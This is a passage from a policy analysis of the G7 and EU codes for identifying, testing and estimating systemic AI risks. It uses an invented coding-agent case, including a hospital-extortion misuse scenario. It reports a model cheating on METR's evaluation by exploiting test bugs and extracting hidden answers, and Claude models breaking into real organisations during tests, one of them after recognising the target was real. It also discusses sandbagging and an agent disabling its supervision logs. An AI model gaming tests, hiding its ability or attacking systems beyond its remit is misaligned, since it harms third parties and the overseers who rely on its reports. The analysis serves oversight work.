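5. Risks to society, individuals and communities, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law.
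6. Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation and, for a second time, harm to privacy.
7. A chain reaction in which one event does considerable damage to a whole city, field of activity or community.

Because the promise applies only "as appropriate", a developer can leave out any risk that is not relevant to its system. The G7 asks developers to document their tests but not to explain why they left a risk out. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a developer left out a risk deliberately or overlooked it.

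The list also mixes model behaviour (self-replication), harm to people (discrimination) and ways for harm to spread (chain reactions), whereas the EU Code separates them.

### The two routes in the EU Code

Under Commitment 2, a signatory identifies systemic risks by two routes. The first is a fixed list of four "specified" risks, which every signatory must assess for every model, whatever the model is for. Samwald and colleagues define them as follows:

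- **CBRN:** the model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage they can do.
- **Loss of control:** humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
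- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort behaviour or beliefs strategically, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

The second route is an open search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A signatory must carry out the search but may conclude that it found none.

### The open search, step by step

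The company first lists risks that could come from its model and might be systemic. It must draw on examples that include major accidents, damage to critical sectors, discrimination, the concentration of power, and risks to public mental health, freedom of expression, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. The examples also include illegal, hateful or false content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

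The company must consider general information, such as research literature, incident databases and interviews with experts, as well as information about the model itself or similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's panel of independent scientists and any other initiative that the Office endorses for this purpose. The Office can therefore make every signatory consider a risk without amending the EU Code, for example by publishing a warning about models that encourage self-harm. Signatories could still decide that the risk was not systemic.

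**Analysing the sources.** Samwald and colleagues list 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities (what a model can do), 10 propensities (what it tends to do) and 13 "affordances and other sources" (the model's configuration and surroundings). The last group includes the tools a model can use, the number of its users and how easily someone could steal it or remove its safeguards.

Harm usually requires a combination of capability, tendency and access. A capability is not a risk by itself, since the ability to find software flaws also helps the people who repair them. A coding agent might be able to break into servers, tend to ignore rules that obstruct its task, and have access to a customer's network. Removing the access would reduce the danger even if the company did not know how to change the tendency, which is a good reason to record the three separately.

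**Analysing the nature of the risk.** The company also checks each risk against nine characteristics. Three are "essential" and repeat the conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the EU market and the ability to spread at scale. The other six are "contributing" characteristics:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows as models become more capable, or appears only in the most capable ones |
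| Reach-dependent | The risk grows as more people and businesses use the model |
| High velocity | Harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond |
| Compounding or cascading | One harm can set off others |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Repair takes extraordinary effort, time or money, or is impossible |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm |

The EU Code has no scoring rule for deciding which risks are systemic. The word "essential" implies that a systemic risk must have all three essential characteristics. A risk with only those three would then presumably qualify, while a risk that lacked one of them would not, even if it had all six contributing characteristics. In cases of doubt, signatories are to interpret the criteria in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm.

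The hardest condition to apply is that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. On a strict reading, only the most advanced models can pose such a risk, while on a looser reading it is enough that these models make the risk substantially worse. A small model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so the strict reading would exclude that risk. But a much more capable model might keep up thousands of personal conversations for months, and fraud of that kind would probably count as systemic on both readings.

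The bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, so a risk stops being specific to those capabilities once cheaper models also pose it. Under the strict reading, the risk would then drop out of the open search just as more people became able to cause the harm. The four specified risks do not have this problem because signatories must assess them in any case.

A company can avoid the argument by searching for risks more broadly than it has to. The summary of METR's template, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), describes a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm in any of the five areas. A company could search on that basis, then apply the stricter legal test and record which risks it removed.

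**Writing scenarios.** For each systemic risk identified by either route, the company then writes scenarios of how the harm might occur. Their number and level of detail need only be "appropriate". A useful scenario specifies who is involved, what they want, what the model does for them and who is harmed. "Criminals misuse the model for hacking" is too vague for a tester to work out what to test.

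These scenarios are the starting point for modelling and estimating the risk. They also affect how much testing a later model needs. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one only if, among other conditions, it foresees no materially different scenario. Vague scenarios make this condition easier to meet, because a scenario such as "criminals misuse the model" covers almost any new danger.

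### How the two lists match

| G7 risk | Place in the EU Code | Match |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Specified risk | Close; the EU Code also names accidents |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Specified risk (cyber offence) | Close; the EU Code concentrates on large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Health and safety | Mostly the open search; cyber offence covers attacks on infrastructure | Partial |
| Self-replication and training other models | Specified risk (loss of control) | The EU category is much wider |
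| Bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law | Open search, under fundamental rights | No specified risk |
| Threats to democracy and human rights, including disinformation | Harmful manipulation and the open search | Partial |
| Chain reaction | Contributing characteristic (compounding or cascading) | A characteristic, not a category |

Loss of control includes self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. A model that misled its supervisors without copying itself would fit this category but not the G7's item on self-replication.

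Harmful manipulation covers only some disinformation, because it requires a strategic effort to influence a large population or important decision-makers. If a chatbot invents facts and gives millions of voters the wrong polling date, nobody has targeted them, so this is not manipulation in the EU sense. The company would have to find the risk through the open search, whose examples include both false content and democratic processes.

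Bias and privacy also come up in the open search. "Discriminatory bias" is one of the listed propensities, so a company will come across it when analysing sources of risk. But that does not oblige the company to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. The closest of the four specified risks is manipulation that exploits people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or ethnic origin.

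The G7's "chain reaction" is better treated as a characteristic of other risks than as a separate risk. A company can check, for each risk on its list, whether one failure would set off others, but it can hardly test for chain reactions in general.

### How the compulsory list changed

The experts who drafted the EU Code began with a longer list of systemic risks. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, their first draft, of 14 November 2024, had six: offensive cyber, CBRN, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Another law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, includes disinformation in the manipulation category.

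The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), open for comment until mid-January 2025, reduced the six risks to five. It moved automated AI research into a category called "loss of human oversight". It also dropped the word "disinformation" from the manipulation category but kept election interference and distorted public debate as examples.

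The second draft kept discrimination among the compulsory risks, but only if it was "large-scale" and "illegal". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had objected to both words in its comments on the first draft (CDT, 2024). It feared that "large-scale" would give discrimination against small minorities a lower priority, and pointed out that it was not yet clear exactly how anti-discrimination law applied to these models.

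The second draft also set out the considerations behind the list. Besides the legal definition and the nature of each risk, the drafters considered three practical matters: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least part of it could be assessed. The G7 Code was the first international framework they named, so it had an acknowledged but modest part in the choice of risks.

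Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), signatories would select the risks that were "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Only CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation remained compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that discrimination had moved to an optional list, alongside risks to the environment and democratic processes.

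The final text of July 2025 kept the four compulsory risks and replaced an optional list with the open search. Signatories must now draw on examples that include discrimination and privacy when they compile their lists. This is stronger than an invitation to consider them, but weaker than the second draft's treatment of discrimination, because a company may still remove either risk from its list at the third step.

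For a specified risk, a signatory has to define measurable tiers and analyse the risk for each model. But if it decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, it only has to describe its search process to the AI Office.

### Objections from both sides

Rights groups and others objected to the third draft. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European commissioner for digital policy, called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow a text that legislators had agreed on. It warned that leading providers could disrupt Europe's economy and democracy if they adopted extreme political positions, made election manipulation easier or contributed to discrimination.

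CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes a fuller legal case. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and recital 110 gives bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. CDT argues that the Code's drafters added a second requirement. In its view, once a model is powerful enough to count as having systemic risk, its reach alone can magnify existing harms, so a provider should not also have to show that each harm comes from the model's most advanced capabilities.

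This argument is weaker than it first appears, because the second condition is in the Act and a drafter could not simply leave it out. Article 3(65) requires the risk itself to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and mentions "reach" only as one way for the impact to be significant.

CDT also argues that discrimination can meet the condition. It cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is useful evidence that a rights harm can grow with a model's capabilities, and it fits the first contributing characteristic well. Smaller models show prejudice too, so discrimination would count as a "specific" risk only on a looser reading of the term.

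The drafters also had a practical reason for demoting these risks. They thought that other laws would address them better, including the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, data protection law and the EU's laws on digital services and markets. CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's heavier rules apply to certain high-risk systems, and a product can contain a very powerful model without being one of them. Even for a high-risk system, the risk-management duty covers only what its maker can reasonably fix through design or information, which may not include a bias in the underlying model.
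- Data protection law might not apply to a given model at all. European regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

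CDT has the stronger argument on this point. A risk that another law addresses is no less systemic under Article 3(65), and Article 55 contains no exception for such risks. The 2026 amendment also weakened the drafters' position by delaying the duties for high-risk systems.

In *EU AI Act* (March 2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk with plausible scenarios that developers can measure. It proposed moving the other three risks to the optional list, at least until a review two years later. The company cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current models. It also saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major role in misinformation on platforms, and it called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario".

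Hugging Face's main concern was fairness to small developers. If scientists do not agree on how to measure a risk, nobody can prove that they have assessed it properly. A large company can still produce a long report, but a small team that relies on open, collaborative research may not be able to. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open development, but the point is reasonable.

The drafters answered that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted this because small teams were already building models with leading performance. The chairs and vice-chairs partly conceded the problem in their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to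 update the threshold and make it easier for providers to contest their classification, which would help small developers without removing any risk from the list.

The EU Code also relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that incomplete evidence is not a reason to ignore a serious danger. Signatories accept that they should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. This is a sensible answer to the complaint about evidence, since a company that waited for proof of a biological attack would act too late to prevent it, but it does not answer the complaint about measurement.

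The three disputed risks are not equally hard to measure. Hugging Face's objection is strongest for manipulation, the only specified risk without a sample tier in METR's template. Its view of the other two concerned the models of early 2025 and cannot settle what later models can do.

### Identifying the risks of the coding agent

The invented company must identify risks before it releases its coding agent on 15 March 2027. It must assess all four specified risks, including CBRN, even though it sells a programming tool, because a model trained on enough text to write good software may also have learned a good deal of biology.

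For cyber offence, the company writes this scenario. Five criminals with ordinary computing skills want to extort money from hospitals.

1. They buy normal accounts and tell the agent that they are checking their own company's software.
2. The agent reads the public code of a remote-access program that many hospitals use, and finds a flaw that nobody has reported.
3. It writes a program to exploit the flaw and uses its command line to test it.
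4. The criminals run 200 copies of the agent at once, each adapting the attack to a different hospital.
5. They encrypt patient records and demand payment.

The steps depend on different sources of risk, which the company can test separately. The first step works only if a false story can defeat the safeguards. The second and third require offensive cyber capabilities and access to tools, and the fourth requires the ability to run many copies cheaply. The company should also write a second version of the scenario in which the criminals already know of a flaw and use the agent only to attack many targets. Otherwise, if the agent failed to find new flaws in a test, the company would underestimate the overall risk.

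A scenario for loss of control should not involve criminals. For example, an engineer might ask the agent to speed up a slow system, and the agent might switch off the logs that the company uses to supervise the agent.

In the open search, the company looks at major accidents and critical sectors and finds a risk of shared faults. Suppose 20,000 organisations use the agent, and 5 per cent of them ask it to write the code that renews their security certificates, the digital documents computers use to verify each other's identity. If the agent makes the same mistake each time, 1,000 organisations could lose their online services on the same day. Cyber offence does not cover this risk because it involves no attack.

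The company concludes that the risk is systemic. The impact would be significant if banks and hospitals were among the 1,000, and the fault would spread through every product that contained the code. The risk also seems specific to high-impact capabilities, though this is less obvious because weaker models make more mistakes. Programmers tend to check a weak model's work, but may stop checking an agent that can write whole components and is nearly always right. The risk comes from that trust, which only a very capable model is likely to earn. The risk also grows with the number of users and could cascade from one service to another.

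The company then considers discrimination. A customer might use the agent to write software that sorts job applications, and the software might unfairly reject older applicants. The harm could be serious, and it could spread widely if many employers bought the software. But a much weaker model, or a human programmer, could easily write the same sorting rules. The company therefore decides that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and so is not systemic.

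That decision is defensible on the strict reading, but CDT would probably dispute it. Other parts of the AI Act offer the company little reassurance, because although the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, the duties for such systems begin more than eight months after the agent's release. The company should at least record its reasons and the facts that would change its decision. For example, if customers began to let the agent judge applicants, it would no longer be comparable to a simple sorting program, and the company would need to consider discrimination again.

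## Testing the model and estimating the risks

The hospital scenario describes how criminals might use the coding agent. The invented company still has to test whether the agent could do its part, and estimate how much harm would follow if it did.

Under Action 1, the G7 wants organisations to combine several evaluation methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Both staff and independent outsiders should carry out tests in secure environments. Developers should try to keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that anyone who finds a fault can work out where it came from.

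Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act is stricter about method. It requires standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but it names none and does not mention outside testers. Most of the detail is in Commitment 3 and Appendices 2 and 3 of the EU Code. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

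| Question | G7 Code | Article 55(1)(a) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Staff and independent outsiders | The provider | Staff and independent outsiders, with two exceptions for outsiders |
| With what methods? | A combination, such as red-teaming | Standardised protocols and tools, including adversarial testing | Methods that suit the model and the risk, plus open-ended testing |
| How good must the tests be? | No standard | State of the art | State of the art, valid and reproducible |
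| Where? | In secure environments | No rule | No general rule, but some security measures apply |
| What estimate follows? | None | None | Probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk |

The EU Code uses the term "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the "best practice" that providers already accept among themselves. A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test by saying that its competitors use the same one.

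### From background information to an estimate

Signatories analyse each systemic risk in four steps before release. The steps may overlap, and signatories may have to repeat them.

The company starts with information that does not depend on its own model. For the hospital scenario, it would want to know how often criminals attack hospitals, how many attacks succeed, what they cost and what rival models can already do. Sources include web searches, incident databases, expert panels and surveys of people who might be harmed. This information should shape the tests. If incident reports showed that most attacks on hospitals began with stolen passwords, a test that covered only unknown software flaws would miss the most common route.

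The company then evaluates the model. Samwald and colleagues give examples of methods, which differ a good deal in cost and in what they can reveal:

- Question sets and benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they mostly measure knowledge and narrow skills.
- In task-based evaluations, the model has to do something, such as break into a practice server.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who do not.
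- "Model organisms" are models in which researchers deliberately produce a bad trait, for example to check whether a test would detect it.
- Proxy evaluations use harmless stand-ins for classified material, such as details of nuclear weapons.

An uplift study comes closest to measuring how much better criminals would do with the agent. But it is slow, and its participants are volunteers in a laboratory, where no real hospital is at risk. Whatever methods a company chooses, some of its testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of tasks can reveal only the behaviour its designers thought of.

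Risk modelling connects the test results to the harm. Using its scenarios, the company sets out, event by event, how the model could lead to harm. It then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It may express the result as a word such as "moderate", as a matrix of likelihood against impact, or as ranges of percentages and euros. Even when the result is a single word, the company must use a state-of-the-art method and take account of everything it has learned in the earlier steps.

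### An estimate for the coding agent

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that capable criminals attempt 200 serious attacks on European hospitals a year, and that each successful attack costs EUR 50 million. The company models an attack as four steps, all of which have to work. Its tests suggest that the agent helps with only one step.

| Step | Chance without the agent | Chance with the agent |
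|---|---|---|
| Find a usable flaw | 20% | 20% |
| Turn the flaw into a working attack | 25% | 37.5% |
| Get past the hospital's defences | 40% | 40% |
| Do lasting damage before the hospital restores its systems | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 1% | 1.5% |

Without the agent, there are two successful attacks a year (200 × 1%), compared with three with it (200 × 1.5%). The agent therefore adds one successful attack a year, which amounts to EUR 50 million of harm.

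The company cannot be sure of the 1.5 per cent. Suppose it can say only that the success rate with the agent lies somewhere between 1.1 and 3 per cent:

- at 1.1%, the extra harm is 200 × 0.1% × EUR 50 million = EUR 10 million a year;
- at 3%, it is 200 × 2% × EUR 50 million = EUR 200 million a year.

The top of the range is 20 times the bottom, so a company that reported only the EUR 50 million would hide most of what it knows about its uncertainty.

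Splitting the attack into steps greatly reduces the number of trials needed. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 1 and 1.5 per cent directly, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the company would have to stage about 7,700 whole attacks with the agent and as many without. Testing only the second step, where the agent raises the chance of success from 25 to 37.5 per cent, would take about 210 trials of each kind. However, the company then has to assume that the agent does not change the chances of success at the other three steps. If the agent's attack code is also harder for a hospital to detect, the third figure should rise too, and the estimate is too low.

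An estimate like this helps the company compare options. If a new safeguard cut the second step to 28 per cent, the overall success rate would fall to 1.12 per cent and the extra harm to EUR 12 million. The company can also see which assumptions matter. The number of attempts deserves as much attention as the success rate, because a tool that is easy to use attracts new attackers. If attempts doubled to 400 at a success rate of 1.5 per cent, there would be six successes instead of two, and the extra harm would be EUR 200 million.

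The figure is a poor guide to disasters, however. An average of EUR 50 million could mean that every attack costs about that much, or that 99 in 100 cost nothing and the hundredth costs EUR 5 billion. The second case should matter much more under a law about systemic risk. The calculation also leaves out deaths, unless the company assigns them a monetary value.

Experience will not correct the estimate quickly either. Even if the agent made no difference, three or more successful attacks would occur by chance in about one year out of three. The number of successful attacks in the first year, whether high or low, would therefore prove little about the agent's effect.

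### What makes a test good enough

For the full assessment before release, Samwald and colleagues require evaluations with three qualities.

Internal validity means the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws. A company can show this by using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions and closely reviewing what the model did in each run. It must also keep test material out of the training data. If the coding agent's training data included the solution to a hacking challenge, a perfect score would show only that the agent had memorized the answer.

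External validity means that the test results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The company should record how its test environment differs from the real world. For instance, a practice network that nobody is defending is easier to attack than a hospital network with a security team.

Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Peer review can help show that results are reproducible, as can giving the AI Office the test code and a description of the environment it runs in.

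External validity is probably the hardest to achieve. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is "very difficult" to learn much from tests beyond the settings in which they are run. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU Code, told NPR that each step from a model to a system, and then to several interacting systems, adds sources of variation to the result. Her point applies to the hospital scenario, in which 200 copies of an agent use tools at the same time. A company that tested one copy in a chat window could achieve high internal validity and still learn little about that attack.

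A test can also understate a model's abilities because the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation is technical work to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it more computing time, better tools, better prompts or extra training. At a minimum, signatories must match two things:

- the elicitation skills of the people who would misuse the model in the company's own scenarios;
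- the conditions in which customers will use the model, including its tools and the software around it.

Because of the first point, the scenarios have some effect on how the model is tested. The five criminals in the hospital scenario have ordinary computing skills and normal accounts, so testers can match them fairly easily. If the company also wrote a scenario about a professional gang, its testers would have to work as hard on the model as that gang would. The general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation limits how much a company can gain by writing scenarios only about unskilled criminals.

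Signatories must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Better prompts alone may not solve that problem, because the model may already understand the task.

The company must also test its safeguards. The more it relies on a safeguard when it calls a risk acceptable, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard, including against people trying to defeat it. In the hospital scenario, the criminals claim to be checking their own company's software. Testers should try many versions of that story, in several languages and over long conversations, before the company relies on the agent to refuse.

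### Testers, access and time

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues suggest that testers have qualifications such as a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or a widely used evaluation method they developed. A team that knew machine learning but had no experience with hospital networks would not be qualified to evaluate the scenario above.

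The team needs adequate access to the model. As appropriate, this includes the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought (the working text that many models produce before they answer), and the version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" model that has not learned to refuse requests. If testers used only the public version and it declined to attack a practice server, they could not tell whether it lacked the skill or was refusing. The difference matters because criminals might find a way round a refusal.

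The company must also provide relevant information, computing power, staff and engineers who can fix faulty tests. As a guide, Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. This includes time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results.

For a release on Monday 15 March 2027, testing would have to start by 15 February and would end on Friday 12 March, leaving the company a weekend to respond to the results. The company should start earlier, especially if the tests are new or it expects to repeat them after adding safeguards.

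### When outsiders must test

A signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to running its own tests. An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. Evaluators must also know the field, protect their information properly and agree to keep commercial secrets if they need access to them. They get the same kind of access, information and time as internal teams. The signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission, because a signatory that knew the questions could train its next model to answer them.

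There are two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second applies if the company looked early for qualified evaluators, promptly notified those it identified, and still failed to appoint any. One way to search is a public call open for 20 business days. This period is separate from the guide period for testing, and the two may well run one after the other. To have any chance of outside tests before the March release, the invented company would have to open a call by 18 January, and even that leaves no time to choose an evaluator or sign a contract.

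A company that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Several companies may need this exception because, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the labs depend on a handful of small groups. A company could also abuse the exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then reporting that it had found nobody, so the AI Office would need to look at the terms of the call as well as its length.

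The G7 asks for independent external testing and lists no exceptions. But its code is voluntary and does not define independence, so the EU rule is much harder to evade.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The first exception saves a company from repeating work on a model that is hardly different from an old one. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. A model can therefore pass for biological weapons and fail for cyber offence. Three conditions apply:

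1. The company foresees no materially different scenario for that risk.
2. On relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, which may be light ones, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference, for instance in design, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

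The reference model must have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its report. Alternatively, a model that was on the market before the EU Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without such an assessment. In both cases, the company must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to doubt that its risks are acceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped.

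Benchmarks are the weakest part of this test. If the old and new models both score 98 per cent, the benchmark may be too easy to show that one is much more capable. Companies must add a safety margin for measurement error, but a margin of a few points does not help when the questions are too easy to distinguish the models.

The coding agent is the invented company's first model of its class, so the company has no assessed model of its own to compare it with. Suppose that in the autumn of 2027 it sells a version that is cheaper to run and scores slightly lower on every benchmark. For CBRN risks, the new version might well qualify as similarly safe. For cyber offence, the lower price is a problem. If each copy costs a tenth as much to run, the criminals can afford 2,000 copies instead of 200, and the less capable agent may do more damage. The company could hardly claim that the difference in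 running costs was unimportant, even though every score had fallen.

### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an independent evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The result depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

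| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model built exploits into its trial submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

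None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheats as successes partly measures how good the model is at cheating. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

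The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals roughly a year and a half of progress. A company with a risk tier at 24 hours would place the same model below the tier or far above it, depending on one scoring rule. METR did not consider any of the values robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is plausible, though it rests partly on the developer's own numbers.

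A developer that reported only the 11.3 hours would have followed METR's standard method and still misled its readers. METR gave all three values and its reasons for distrusting them, which is the kind of disclosure needed for internal validity. It also warned that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory might get a different rate from the same model.

The cheating was evidence about the model's tendencies. METR found some reassurance in it, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI detected and shared other incidents from inside the company. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, but it makes a clean result from the next model hard to interpret. According to METR, testers cannot use ordinary pre-release tests to determine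 whether such a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehavior, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Tests that broke into real companies

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more basic failure. Its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

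Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where to look. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environment.

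The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name as the target. In four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its infrastructure.
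- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six, about one in 23,500. Companies now run so many tests that even failures this rare are almost bound to occur. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but the company discovered them only in late July. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

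Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. That is fair for much of what happened, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real and did not stop in any of them. Anthropic explains that the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but that is a poor reason to keep attacking a company it knew to be real. Mythos 5 observed early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

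These cases show a tension in the EU Code's approach to testing. Good elicitation requires running a capable model with tools and few safeguards, in an environment realistic enough to produce useful results, but this is also the most dangerous way to run it. Anthropic had switched off the monitoring and filters it uses for public models, and says they would have blocked this behaviour.

The G7's plain request for "secure environments" fits the problem rather well. The nearest rule in the EU Code is to use sandboxes, or isolated environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company. Claude used an open connection to attack other people's systems but did not try to copy itself out, so a company that read the rule narrowly might not think to check for such attacks.

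The invented company could prevent much of the danger with simple measures. Before each run, its software could try to connect to an outside address from the test machine and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. The company's instructions to the agent could list the systems it may attack, which Anthropic thinks might have been enough to keep Claude off the internet. A person, or at least another program, should watch the logs during the test.

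### How much outsiders may see and publish

For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its practices. This is good access by the standards of the EU Code, although METR does not list the model's internal calculations among what it received.

The contract was less favourable, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions and that it understood the review was meant to protect secrets. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. The EU Code's definition of independence covers freedom in reaching conclusions but does not expressly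 cover freedom to publish them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. At the end of September, six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, though all of these commitments are voluntary.

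Anthropic acted on its pledge within weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices, with company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally protected exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut. These terms are a clear improvement on the June contract with OpenAI.

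Most evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level may publish without permission. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological safety, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Some control over publication is reasonable for a test of knowledge about dangerous viruses, but a company could also use that control to suppress an unwelcome result.

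Giving an evaluator more access can make it less independent. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and agreed to pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. A fee for one evaluation need not make a large consulting firm dependent on its client, but a continuing joint business is harder to reconcile with the EU Code's definition of independence. Anthropic would therefore be unwise to rely on Accenture alone for the external tests the Code requires.

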